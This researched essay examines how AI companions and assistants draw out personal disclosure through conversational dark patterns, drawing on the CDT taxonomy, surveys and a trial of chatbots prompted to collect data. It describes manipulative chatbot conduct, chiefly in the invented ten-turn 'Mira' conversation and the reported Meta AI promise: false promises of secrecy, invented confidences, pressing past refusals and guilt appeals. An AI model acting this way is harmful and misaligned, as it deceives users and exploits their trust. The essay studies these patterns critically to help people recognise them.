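# Conversational Dark Patterns: How AI Companions and Agents Elicit Personal Disclosure

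## What a conversational dark pattern is

A dark pattern is a design choice that deceives, pressures or manipulates people into acting against their own interests. The term comes from websites and apps, where the trick is usually in the screen layout. A conversational dark pattern works through what a chatbot says and when it says it. Suppose a woman opens a companion app and types that she is tired. The chatbot replies that it has had a lonely day too, and that anything she tells it will stay between the two of them. Then it asks whether she is only tired or has something on her mind. She had meant only to grumble about work, but she writes that she is nine weeks pregnant and has not told her employer.

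Mira is a chatbot and could not have had a lonely day, and the company that runs the app now holds the message, whatever the chatbot promised. Yet every sentence was friendly, and a real friend might have written most of them. The terms for describing what went wrong come largely from older work on screen interfaces.

### From the button to the sentence

Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed the term "dark pattern" in a July 2010 blog post. *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010) contrasts ordinary bad design, which results from laziness or error, with design that uses "a solid understanding of human psychology" to trick people. His examples included airlines that slip insurance into the basket and sites that ask for an email password to find a user's friends, then write to those friends in the user's name. He excluded outright scams because he was interested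 in the practices of respectable companies. His website has since moved from darkpatterns.org to deceptive.design (Deceptive Patterns, *Dr Harry Brignull*), and "deceptive pattern" is now a common synonym.

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, define a dark pattern more tightly, as a design that benefits an online service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they had full information and real alternatives. They describe each pattern by five attributes. It may make one option take more effort than another (asymmetric), conceal how it influences the user (covert), create a false belief (deceptive), hold back or delay information, or take choices away (restrictive). Persuasion alone does not qualify. Several photographs of a product may help sell it without subverting the buyer's decision. By the same reasoning, a warm tone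 or a kind question is not in itself a dark pattern.

That study depended on web pages that stay the same. A crawler visited about 11,000 shopping sites, put products in the cart and collected the text along the way, and software then grouped similar passages for experts to inspect. Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited, and treated the figure as a minimum. A chatbot, by contrast, writes each reply anew, so two people who type the same words may get different answers, and a screenshot of one manipulative reply doesn't show how often the chatbot produces others like it. A dark pattern in a chatbot is therefore a tendency, which researchers have to measure over many conversations.

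Intent is harder to place as well. Brignull had in mind a designer who meant to trick someone. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology that applies 37 known patterns to chatbots, point out that a language model may produce a manipulative sentence that no designer planned. They therefore judge patterns from the user's side, whether or not anyone intended them. Not everyone would follow them. When Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from research and policy, eight included the designer's intent, and the authors found a family of related concerns with no single definition behind it. (Legal definitions, as Joshi and colleagues note, are narrower than the ones designers use.)

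A definition that requires intent would probably excuse operators too easily. Joshi and colleagues observe that different patterns appear on different platforms, which suggests that design choices shape them even when nobody wrote the offending sentence. Developers choose the training data and the goals of later training, and they can tune a model to prolong conversations or adopt a tender manner.

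A screen shows the user's alternatives, so anyone can see that a cookie banner with a large "accept" and a faint "decline" favours accepting. In conversation, manners put pressure on the user to answer, even though she looks freer because she can say anything or close the app. People tend to confide in someone who has confided in them, which psychologists call reciprocity, and it feels rude to ignore a question from someone who has just been kind. Joshi and colleagues list reciprocity among the human habits that chatbot design can exploit, and they argue that such designs can influence even people who know they are talking to software.

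### Companions, assistants and agents

Mira is a companion, a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant in a continuing relationship. Replika and Character.AI offer companions. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot for tasks and questions. An agent acts for its user through connected accounts, websites or tools, for instance by reading an inbox and then booking a flight. It can therefore find personal facts that the user never mentioned.

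These words describe what companies offer, but people don't limit themselves to the intended uses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these people, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. A study of companion apps alone would miss most of the confiding people do in chatbots.

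A persona is the name, character and manner that a chatbot keeps up. The operator typically sets it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally do not see. Mira's system prompt would include her name and gentle manner. It might also include an instruction to find out about a user's health or spending. The chatbot would then have a hidden incentive, which is a goal of the operator's that shapes the replies without the user's knowledge. Users write personas too. In the Elon survey, 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality, so a persona alone is not evidence of manipulation.

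### How deep a disclosure goes

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal facts, thoughts or feelings. The usual framework for it is Social Penetration Theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor presented in 1973 to explain how relationships develop. They described disclosure by its breadth, the range of topics two people discuss, and its depth, how private the discussion of each topic becomes. Acquaintances may discuss many topics at little depth. Breadth and depth both tend to increase as people grow closer.

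Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, built a four-level scale of disclosure depth for testing chatbots, with sample remarks written by a language model. Small talk that discloses nothing, such as a plan to fetch a latte, falls below the scale. At the first level, public information, the speaker mentions looking over sketches for the casing of a new device. At the second, personal preference, the speaker loves how a prototype feels in the hand. At the third, personal meaning, the speaker wants to be creative director but cannot tell whether the attraction is the spotlight or the control. At the fourth, emotional vulnerability, the speaker feels their chest tighten before they send off work and feels like a fraud about to be found out. A second model scores each remark by checking it for information, thoughts and feelings about the self, and rating each of these as shallow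 or deep. A remark with two or more deep elements is scored at the top level.

How deeply people disclose also depends on the other party. Kwok and colleagues cite research from the 1970s in which people answered a disclosure with one about as intimate. Mira's remark about its lonely day relies on this effect. Kwok and colleagues also cite a 1997 study by Arthur Aron and others in which strangers grew closer by answering a series of increasingly personal questions. A companion that makes its questions more personal over several weeks could have a similar effect.

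The scale measures intimacy, which is a poor guide to how much harm a disclosure could do if misused. A home address is shallow, yet it identifies a person better than a confession of self-doubt does. Users seem to know this. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, several of whom talked freely about their feelings and mental health but held back their full names and photographs.

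### Why people confide in software

People confided in chatbots long before the programs were very capable. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for keywords and turned the user's words into a question or a prompt to continue, with no representation of their meaning. Weizenbaum later recalled that after a few exchanges with the program, his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room.

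Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, at Stanford, argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people automatically apply social rules to computers, without believing that computers are people. In one of their experiments, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave it higher ratings than those who used a different one, as if out of politeness. If Reeves and Nass were right, reminding people that Mira is software will not necessarily undo the effect of its friendliness.

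But people also confide in chatbots because they are not human. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees found it easier to open up to Replika because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Others valued that a chatbot has no mutual friends to gossip with. The appeal seems to depend on the chatbot being both human enough to respond and mechanical enough to be safe. Some people hold back when a chatbot seems less human. One interviewee was more careful with ChatGPT, which felt like "the very intelligent box that I put information into". Several said they had shared more with companions than they intended. This is a small group speaking from memory, and most of them had chosen an app whose purpose is intimacy.

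Many people say that confiding in AI helps them. In the Elon survey, 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. One respondent described putting on a smile so friends and family would not worry, but telling the chatbot the truth about being depressed. Kwok and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho and others in which disclosure to a chatbot had emotional effects comparable to disclosure to a person.

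The evidence on loneliness is thinner. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a poll of 496 American adults, 10% said chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% said chatbots had made it worse, 45% reported no change, and the rest had never used one. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and another that linked heavy use to more loneliness. A blanket ban on chatbots inviting confidences would take something valuable from people, including some who have few other people to confide in.

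### How many people confide in chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Far fewer adults use them for emotional support or advice (10%) or for companionship (4%), according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

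The Elon researchers found a much larger share, 27% of adult internet users, because they counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of that group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. In the methodology for *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) report a sample of 1,000 for Elon's group and a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points.

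Within that group, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that their conversations were private. So at least some people confide in AI without much trust that what they say will stay private, which fits what Chiu and Foote heard in their interviews.

Young people also confide in chatbots, though several of the headline figures count any chatbot use, not just confiding. Pew found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion for some purpose, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,211 people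 aged 9 to 17. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world, and 33% said they had an AI companion, according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). In the Netherlands, 23% of AI users aged 16 to 34 said they sometimes shared more with a chatbot than with the person closest to them. This figure comes second-hand from *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend* by SOMI, a campaigning foundation in dispute with Snap over its chatbot.

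Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 22% of American chatbot users have felt manipulated. This figure doesn't measure how common dark patterns are, because people can feel manipulated by a clumsy sales pitch, and covert influence works best when they don't notice it.

### Volunteered, needed and elicited information

Surveys of this kind count disclosures but don't record how each one came about. Information is volunteered when the user would have shared it anyway, as when a man opens Replika to talk about his divorce. It is needed when a task cannot go ahead without it, such as the traveller's name when an agent books an international flight. It is elicited when the chatbot's conduct causes a disclosure that the user would not otherwise have made.

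A request for needed information also leads to disclosure, but a traveller asked for a name to make a booking can see what it is for and can give up the booking rather than share it. Such a request can still lead to abuse if the information is later used for something else. Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns*, recall that Facebook asked people for phone numbers for a genuine purpose, securing their accounts, but then used the numbers to target advertisements.

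Elicitation can be very useful to the user, as when a chatbot asks a withdrawn user about thoughts of suicide and draws out something they would have kept back. Elicitation becomes a dark pattern when it works by deception, pressure or manipulation and runs against the person's interests. Mira's invented loneliness and its promise of secrecy would both count as deception.

Elicitation is harder to prove because its definition depends on what the user would have said otherwise. A transcript can show that Mira asked and the woman answered, but not whether she would have kept quiet with a plainer chatbot. To find that out, researchers need to observe comparable people talking to a chatbot that behaves differently.

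The principle of data minimisation in European data-protection law is hard to apply to AI companions. It allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. For a flight booking, the purpose sets a fairly clear limit. A companion's stated purpose is company, so its operator could defend almost any question about a person's life as part of getting to know them.

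## How known dark patterns carry over to conversation

Designers and regulators have been listing manipulative tricks on screens since 2010, and many of those tricks also work in conversation. Joshi and colleagues, whose taxonomy for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) came out on 29 May 2026, went through the older lists and asked which entries could occur in a chatbot. They collected named patterns from research on websites, games, social media, robots and virtual reality, and discarded those that did not fit. For each of the rest, they worked out what a chatbot version would look like and searched for examples in press reports, in current products and in their own test prompts. (The report describes the raw material as hundreds of taxonomies. In the abstract reproduced by the Social Science Research Council it is hundreds of patterns, which seems likelier.)

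They arrived at 37 patterns in five groups. Their summary table has 33 rows, but the total is 37 if paired names such as "auto-play / infinite scroll" count as two.

| Group | Patterns | One of CDT's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | 9 | A chatbot promises to keep a secret that its operator can read |
| Informationally misleading design | 8 | A chatbot claims that it never makes things up |
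| User autonomy compromised for engagement | 4 | A reply ends with a teaser for the next one |
| False social and emotional connection | 7 | A companion discusses a film it "watched" |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | 9 | Replika sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that the user cannot open without paying |

Starting from old lists makes it easier to find variants of known tricks than to find new ones. Joshi and colleagues did include sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, which they regard as new. But they have no separate entry for a companion that asks increasingly intimate questions over several weeks, which no web form could do.

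### Data patterns in settings and storage

Most of the nine data patterns work through settings, storage and account rules rather than through the conversation itself. They matter more in a chatbot mainly because people type such private things into it.

Default sharing is the simplest of these patterns. *Shaping Choices in the Digital World* (2019), a report by France's data-protection authority, CNIL, describes it as a pre-ticked box for sharing information. Chatbots usually store conversations by default. ChatGPT, for example, saves every conversation unless the user deletes it or has chosen a temporary chat. Leaving this default in place can give a company a month-by-month record of a user's divorce, whereas leaving a box ticked on a shopping site might put them on a mailing list.

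In disguised data collection, a company says it needs data to improve the service but also uses it for something else, such as profiling the user. The closest screen-based pattern in CNIL's list is "improving the experience", where a site promises better customisation in return for more data. Chatbot operators have an unusually good excuse, since a chatbot often does give better answers when it remembers more. Users cannot see which details the personalisation needs, so they cannot tell when the operator collects more. Joshi and colleagues' strongest example is Meta AI, which gives people no way to keep their chats out of model training.

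Contact harvesting, or "address book leeching", goes back to the sites Brignull described in 2010, which asked for an email password and then wrote to the user's friends. An agent with inbox access doesn't need to trick the user, who has already given it access to the contacts for another task. People also name their friends when they ask a chatbot to draft a message. Joshi and colleagues suggest that operators could build "shadow address books" from such mentions, but they report no case of it. Their closest example is a ChatGPT feature for finding friends who also use the service. Any harm would fall partly on people who never opened the app, and the user's consent doesn't protect them. *Addressing the Digital Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues* (Huguenin, Humbert and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interdependent privacy" for situations where one person's actions compromise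 another's privacy.

Difficult deletion also has a long history. In January 2016, people who tried to deactivate a Facebook account saw photographs of recent contacts and a message that these friends would miss them. *Tales from the Dark Side* (Bösch, Erb and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the screen and explains it as an appeal to the need to belong. The chatbot examples in CDT's report are less emotional. Google, for instance, keeps "some information" about people's use of its services until they delete their whole Google account, even if they have deleted their data from one product. Companions probably add an emotional obstacle, since a user may feel that closing the account would kill Mira. Mira can also tell the user that it will miss him, without relying on real friends as Facebook did.

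Joshi and colleagues list two more data patterns of this sort. The first is making personal information public. Meta AI users pressed "share", perhaps to show a chat to a friend, and many did not realise that strangers could then find it. The second is coercion, which they illustrate with a researcher who switched off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work. That label seems wrong, because a penalty can only coerce people who know about it beforehand. This case sounds more like a missing warning.

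### Data patterns in the chatbot's replies

Repeated prompting, false promises of secrecy and requests timed for when the user is distressed all appear in the chatbot's own messages, so an auditor who read only the settings page would miss them.

CDT classifies repeated prompting as "privacy zuckering", a term whose meaning has changed a good deal since 2010. Dark Patterns' *Privacy Zuckering* (2010), an entry on Brignull's original website, defined it as the use of confusing jargon and interfaces to trick people into sharing more about themselves than they want to. Its example was Facebook's new privacy settings, which made users visit several pages to get full privacy. The name, a dig at Mark Zuckerberg, came from a public suggestion to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF preferred "evil interfaces", which it considered less personal and easier to understand.

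The chat version does not confuse the user. Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude which furniture would suit a feng shui room, and both asked for the room's layout and dimensions, its existing furniture and the budget. This is a poor example of a dark pattern, because a sensible recommendation depends on knowing what will fit. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful, but they worry about persistent questioning by chatbots whose operators gain from long conversations and from the data.

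A more recent list from the French regulator, CNIL's *Typology of Deceptive Patterns Practices* (2026), has a tighter definition, though for social media. In "continuous prompting", a service repeatedly asks users for personal data, pushing them to provide more than its purpose requires. The furniture question meets neither condition, because it was relevant and the chatbots had only just begun to ask.

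Bösch and colleagues describe a subtler way of asking twice. A site asks for a lot of personal data, lets the user skip the form, and then asks only for an email address. People who have just refused a large request are more likely to grant a small one, because the smaller request feels like a concession they should return. A companion could ask for the whole story of a break-up and, if the user hesitates, ask only for the former partner's name.

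The false promise of secrecy, "just between you and us", is CDT's most convincing case. CNIL described the on-screen version as a request for unnecessary data with an assurance that the data will stay invisible or under the user's control, as when a social network asks which school someone attended. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, it answered "spill the tea, I'm all ears... your secret's safe with me". They asked whether it promised not to tell, and it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Meta AI could not keep that promise, which it made as the user was deciding whether to speak, because staff at chatbot companies may read chat logs for moderation, development and research. Joshi and colleagues add that the chat format itself suggests privacy, since it looks like a message to one person.

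"Safety blackmail" means timing a request for personal information to a moment of stress. CNIL's original example was a site that asks for extra details just after someone has changed a password, when they want to finish quickly and assume the request has to do with security. For the chatbot version, Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for help understanding lab results. It answered, then offered to interpret the actual report if the user shared it, and suggested leaving out the name and ID number. A frightened patient might well upload more than they had planned to, but the offer followed from what the user had asked, and the advice to remove identifying details reduced the risk. A clearer case would be a companion that waits until someone is crying about a diagnosis and then asks who their insurer is.

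### How warmth prepares the ground

The patterns in CDT's social group often collect no information themselves but make a later request easier to grant. Researchers had already made this argument about home robots, whose cuteness can create a bond that draws attention away from the data they gather. Joshi and colleagues extend it to the appearance of companions and add "playacting", in which a chatbot pretends to have memories, feelings or experiences. Feigned vulnerability is a form of playacting that invites the user to confide in return. Flattery and constant agreement make confessing feel safe. Simulated care gives the chatbot a reason to ask personal questions. It can begin before the first message, as on Replika's welcome screen, where the company promises "a companion that truly cares".

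The best evidence on how people react to such behaviour comes from simpler software. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2023) surveyed 80 adult smartphone users in English-speaking countries about times when an automated system had spoken to them in a way they disliked. Eleven of them then kept a diary of irritating notifications for about a week, gave interviews and joined workshops. The researchers identified four manipulative tactics. Some systems played on emotions, for instance by claiming to miss the user (21% of survey respondents described something like this). Others were pushy (26%), "mothered" the user (8%) or were passive-aggressive (6%). These percentages show how many respondents recalled each tactic when asked for bad experiences, not how often systems use it.

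Most participants recognized the tactics and resented them. One wrote of apps that "try to make me feel bad for ignoring them". But the messages were mostly scripted notifications, sent to everyone and often obviously fake. Alberts and colleagues expect the risk of deception to grow with chatbots, particularly among children and people unfamiliar with the technology. Several participants also said that familiarity has to be earned over time, which a companion in a sense does when it remembers someone's bad week.

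CDT took two of its pattern names from this study, but one changed its meaning. Alberts and colleagues treated "obviously faking capacities" as an anti-pattern, a clumsy choice that annoys people because they can see the pretence. Joshi and colleagues list it as a dark pattern, and the danger with a fluent chatbot is that the pretence is no longer obvious.

CDT's report treats few of these behaviours as wrong in every setting. Some people want a companion that role-plays, and Joshi and colleagues say that many patterns become worrying mainly in combination. But they would rule out playing on users' emotions in every case. CNIL described an earlier, on-screen form of this tactic as "blaming the individual". For example, a news site might reproach a reader for using an ad blocker. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* reports that when users of the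 companion app Cute AI try to leave, they must choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

### A ten-turn example

In this invented conversation, Daniel opens Mira late one night. No single reply would look very sinister in a screenshot.

| Turn | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daniel writes that he can't sleep and asks for help winding down. | Volunteered information |
| 2 | Mira suggests dimming the lights and asks whether noise, coffee or worry is keeping him up. | Helpful question, since the answer changes the advice |
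| 3 | Daniel says it is money, and that he would rather not go into it. | Answer to a fair question, then a refusal |
| 4 | Mira says he can tell it anything, because nobody else will ever see it. | False promise of secrecy, pressing past the refusal |
| 5 | Daniel writes that he is two months behind with the rent. | Disclosure, probably elicited by turn 4 |
| 6 | Mira says it once lost all its savings and was too ashamed to tell anyone, then asks how much he owes. | Invented confidence offered in exchange |
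| 7 | Daniel says he owes £6,000 on a card that his wife doesn't know about. | Deeper disclosure, probably elicited, which now involves his wife |
| 8 | Mira calls him the bravest person it knows and asks which bank issued the card. | Flattery, with a request for data that the advice does not need |
| 9 | Daniel ignores the question and says goodnight. | Second refusal and an attempt to leave |
| 10 | Mira says it trusted him with its own secret, and now he is leaving it alone. | Guilt appeal at goodbye |

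Mira's lost savings are fiction, but Daniel's debt is real and now sits on a server. By turn 10 the fiction has also become something he supposedly owes Mira for. (Joshi and colleagues cite a study in which real companion apps often answered farewells with guilt or similar appeals.)

The labels on Daniel's disclosures include "probably" because he might have mentioned the rent anyway. The labels on Mira's replies don't need this qualifier because the promise in turn 4, for example, is false whatever Daniel would have said. A plainer chatbot would have accepted his refusal in turn 3, perhaps suggested a breathing exercise, and said goodnight when he did.

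### When asking becomes manipulation

One defense of chatbots against CDT's list is that good professionals ask questions all the time. A doctor who never asked follow-up questions would treat patients badly, and a chatbot that guessed a room's dimensions would waste its user's time. If every follow-up question counted as privacy zuckering, the term would be useless, and developers who tried to avoid it would make their chatbots worse.

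The objection is right about questions as such, so a test has to look at how the chatbot gets its answer. CNIL's definition of continuous prompting supplies the ideas of excess and repetition. Alberts and colleagues, for their part, recommend that interfaces be open about their capacities and about the intentions of the companies behind them, let people negotiate how the system treats them, and respect personal boundaries. Put as questions about a particular request, these ideas make a workable test:

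1. Would the answer change the help that the user came for?
2. Is everything that the chatbot said to get the answer true?
3. Does the chatbot accept a refusal, without pressing or reproaching the user?
4. Could the operator tell the user why the chatbot is asking and still expect an answer?

If only the first answer is no, the request is unnecessary and the operator may be collecting too much, but that alone is not manipulation. If any of the other three answers is no, the request is manipulative, even when the information would be useful.

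The furniture questions and the offer to read the lab report pass. Meta AI's promise fails because it is untrue. In Daniel's conversation, turn 2 passes easily. Turn 6 fails because of the invented savings, although "how much do you owe?" would be a good question from a chatbot he had asked for help with a budget. Turn 8 fails because it asks for something irrelevant, and it also fails the fourth question if Mira's operator sells leads to lenders. A chatbot that gently asks a withdrawn user about suicidal thoughts would pass, as long as it made no false promise to get the answer.

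Companions are harder to judge because their stated purpose is so broad that the first question helps little, and the judgment depends mostly on the others. Role-play complicates the second question. A user who has asked Mira to play a bankrupt duchess is not deceived when the character talks about her debts. The fiction stops being innocent when the chatbot uses it to obtain real-world facts, such as the name of the user's bank, or when the user never agreed to a fiction.

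The fourth question is hard to answer in practice because outsiders rarely know why a chatbot asks for information. Answering it requires access to the system prompt, the training goals or the company's plans for the data. A transcript is usually enough to answer the first three, although checking a promise of secrecy also requires some knowledge of the operator's data practices.

### Whether intent matters

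A Meta chatbot could promise to keep a user's secret even if nobody at Meta wrote or wanted that promise. Language models learn from text in which people often make such promises to their friends, so "your secret's safe with me" is a likely reply when someone shares a secret. Calling this a dark pattern seems unfair if the term implies that someone intended to deceive.

Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern must be intentional. Bösch and colleagues reserve the term for techniques that a provider uses on purpose, and call accidental ones anti-patterns. Alberts and colleagues count manipulative social behaviour as a dark pattern regardless of intention, partly because intentions are rarely clear-cut. Joshi and colleagues also set intent aside. They note that attempts to correct a model's behaviour do not always succeed, so a pattern may persist while a company is trying to remove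 it.

The disagreement matters less if identifying a pattern is kept separate from assigning blame for it. Daniel loses the same privacy whether an engineer planned turn 4 or the model picked it up from novels, so intent should count only when judging the operator. A company that learns of false promises and leaves them in place is more to blame than one that has never seen them, and one that rewarded the model for obtaining disclosures is more to blame than either. Ignorance is a weak excuse for this behaviour, since anyone can check for it by typing that they have a secret to tell.

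Michal Luria, who co-wrote CDT's taxonomy, told 404 Media that the incentives that produced dark patterns on social media have not changed. This makes it plausible that companies are slow to remove a profitable pattern, but it is not evidence that any company planned one.

### How often the patterns occur

CDT's examples show that a pattern can occur but give little evidence of how often it does. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they call their examples "indicative demonstrations" and warn that responses vary between sessions and models. They don't report how many prompts they tried before Meta AI made its cross-my-heart promise. For several of the 37 patterns, they have no chatbot case. For example, they know of no company that targets users at vulnerable moments, and they have not seen a chatbot demand payment to prevent the loss of memories or a persona. They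 describe confusing price tiers that make chatbots hard to compare only as something a company could introduce.

Luria went further in the interview, saying that dark patterns are common and shape people's interactions with all the major chatbots. That may be true, but the taxonomy doesn't establish it. Mathur and colleagues could calculate what share of shopping sites used dark patterns because they knew how many sites they had visited, but CDT's report has no comparable total.

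The objection applies much less to the patterns in settings and storage. If ChatGPT saves chats by default, it does so for everyone who leaves the setting alone, and a single check of the settings page can confirm this. Only the patterns in the chatbot's replies need repeated trials, and even there a low rate would not make the problem trivial. A chatbot that falsely promised secrecy in one of every thousand conversations would do so a thousand times in a million conversations, and would tend to do so with people who had a secret to tell.

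## Experiments on getting people to disclose

Researchers can use experiments to test whether someone like Daniel would have mentioned the rent to a plainer chatbot. They randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently, which makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in what people reveal probably comes from the chatbots. The most informative such experiment on chatbots built with language models appeared in 2025, and many summaries misstate its main result.

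### Experiments before today's chatbots

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that consumers revealed intimate information to a computer more readily when it disclosed something about itself (reciprocity) and when the exchange became more intimate step by step. In a second experiment, people who had such an exchange were also more likely to buy a product from the computer. Reciprocity therefore works even when the other party is a machine with nothing personal to reveal, and the rapport it creates can also help sell products.

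Yi-Chieh Lee and others reported a similar effect for a chatbot in 2020. When the chatbot talked about itself, participants disclosed more deeply in return and continued to do so for the rest of the study. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews this and related experiments and adds that the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

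An AI that confides too deeply may even put people off. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, gave 193 university students one scripted session with an AI counsellor that disclosed nothing about itself, a little, or a great deal. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it disclosed a little. When it looked human, their ratings generally rose with the depth of its disclosures. The study measured students' opinions of the counsellor, not what they told it, but it suggests that Mira's story of lost savings might work better if Mira looked human than if Mira looked like a robot.

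Being a machine can also be an advantage. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) recruited 239 people for a spoken health interview with an animated character on a screen. Some participants were told that a computer ran the character, and others that a person in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In each group, a person actually controlled the character for some participants. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, scoring 16.5 on a questionnaire compared with 18.6 for the others, and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person was actually in control made no difference to either measure.

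The questionnaires measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. Gratch and colleagues also left more than a third of the participants out of their analysis, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. Such exclusions can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. According to USC Today, the team's journal article reported that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

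A more recent experiment seems to point the other way. In PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, one of the researchers calls the effects small and says people may still suspect they are talking to a bot. The two results are compatible, since people may dislike being watched by a stranger but still respond warmly to software that seems like a person.

The 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho and others compared confiding in a chatbot with confiding in a person. It had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to talk about their feelings on a matter that concerned them, Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts, and chatbots helped as much as human partners. People may therefore benefit most from disclosing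 the things they would least like a company to keep.

### A trial with four kinds of chatbot

None of these experiments tested a chatbot whose operator wanted to collect personal data. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, did so in a randomised trial with 502 people, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium. They built chatbots with four kinds of behaviour:

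- The benign chatbot simply chatted.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information.
- The user-benefit chatbot gave a useful answer first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered and asked, but it sympathised with the user, told short stories about other people's experiences, avoided judgement and gave assurances of confidentiality.

The researchers called the last three "malicious", and the operator's instructions alone were enough to make them behave that way. Each of the four versions ran on three freely downloadable language models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3), making twelve chatbots, each used by 40 to 45 participants.

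Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They could talk to the chatbot about anything. The researchers told them only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot, because knowing its real purpose would have made them guarded. Afterwards participants rated the chatbot, learned the real purpose and could withdraw their data. The study took about 20 minutes and paid $4.

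To count disclosures, Zhan and colleagues ran every conversation through NuExtract, a language model that pulls specified facts out of text. They had it look for 103 categories of personal information, from names and ages to credit card numbers. They based the categories on privacy laws, official guidelines and research on how sensitive people consider different data. One researcher then coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and NuExtract's agreement with that coding was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Microsoft's Presidio, an older tool, scored 0.32.

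The total is good enough for comparing how much each group disclosed, which is all the researchers used it for. But it gives every item equal weight, so a liking for chess counts as much as a diagnosis. It also doesn't measure the depth of the disclosures or the harm they could do.

### Quantity, truthfulness and trust

All three malicious chatbots obtained more personal information than the benign one, but they differed a good deal from one another.

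| Chatbot | Personal items obtained | Verified cases of false data (40 in all) | Perceived privacy risk | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest, mostly close to none | 3 | Lower than direct and user-benefit | Higher than direct and user-benefit |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 | High | Lower than benign and reciprocal |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | 17 | High | Lower than benign |
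| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | 4 | Lowest of the malicious three | No significant difference from benign |

Most of what participants revealed was fairly ordinary. They mentioned age, hobbies and country most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Some mentioned their health or income, but less often.

The user-benefit chatbot collected no more data than the direct one, although Zhan and colleagues had expected it to collect the most, on the theory that people trade privacy for something useful. One likely reason is that the two chatbots behaved alike in practice. In 54% of its conversations, the direct chatbot also helped with the user's request before asking for data, although nobody had told it to help.

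The benign chatbot rarely asked for personal data in 85% of its conversations, while the malicious ones asked far more often. The difference in how much people disclosed therefore shows mainly that people answer questions. The malicious chatbots did elicit these disclosures, since similar people volunteered very little to the benign one. But a polite and honest chatbot that asked for someone's age and job would probably have gotten plenty of answers too.

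The three malicious chatbots asked for data about equally often, so comparing them with one another shows more about the effect of manner. The reciprocal chatbot, the friendliest of the three, obtained the fewest items. The researchers don't explain why, but their extracts suggest that it had less room to collect facts because it kept to the user's subject and asked questions that followed from it. The direct and user-benefit chatbots tended to go through a list of personal details, asking for a name and age in the middle of a conversation about a difficult job.

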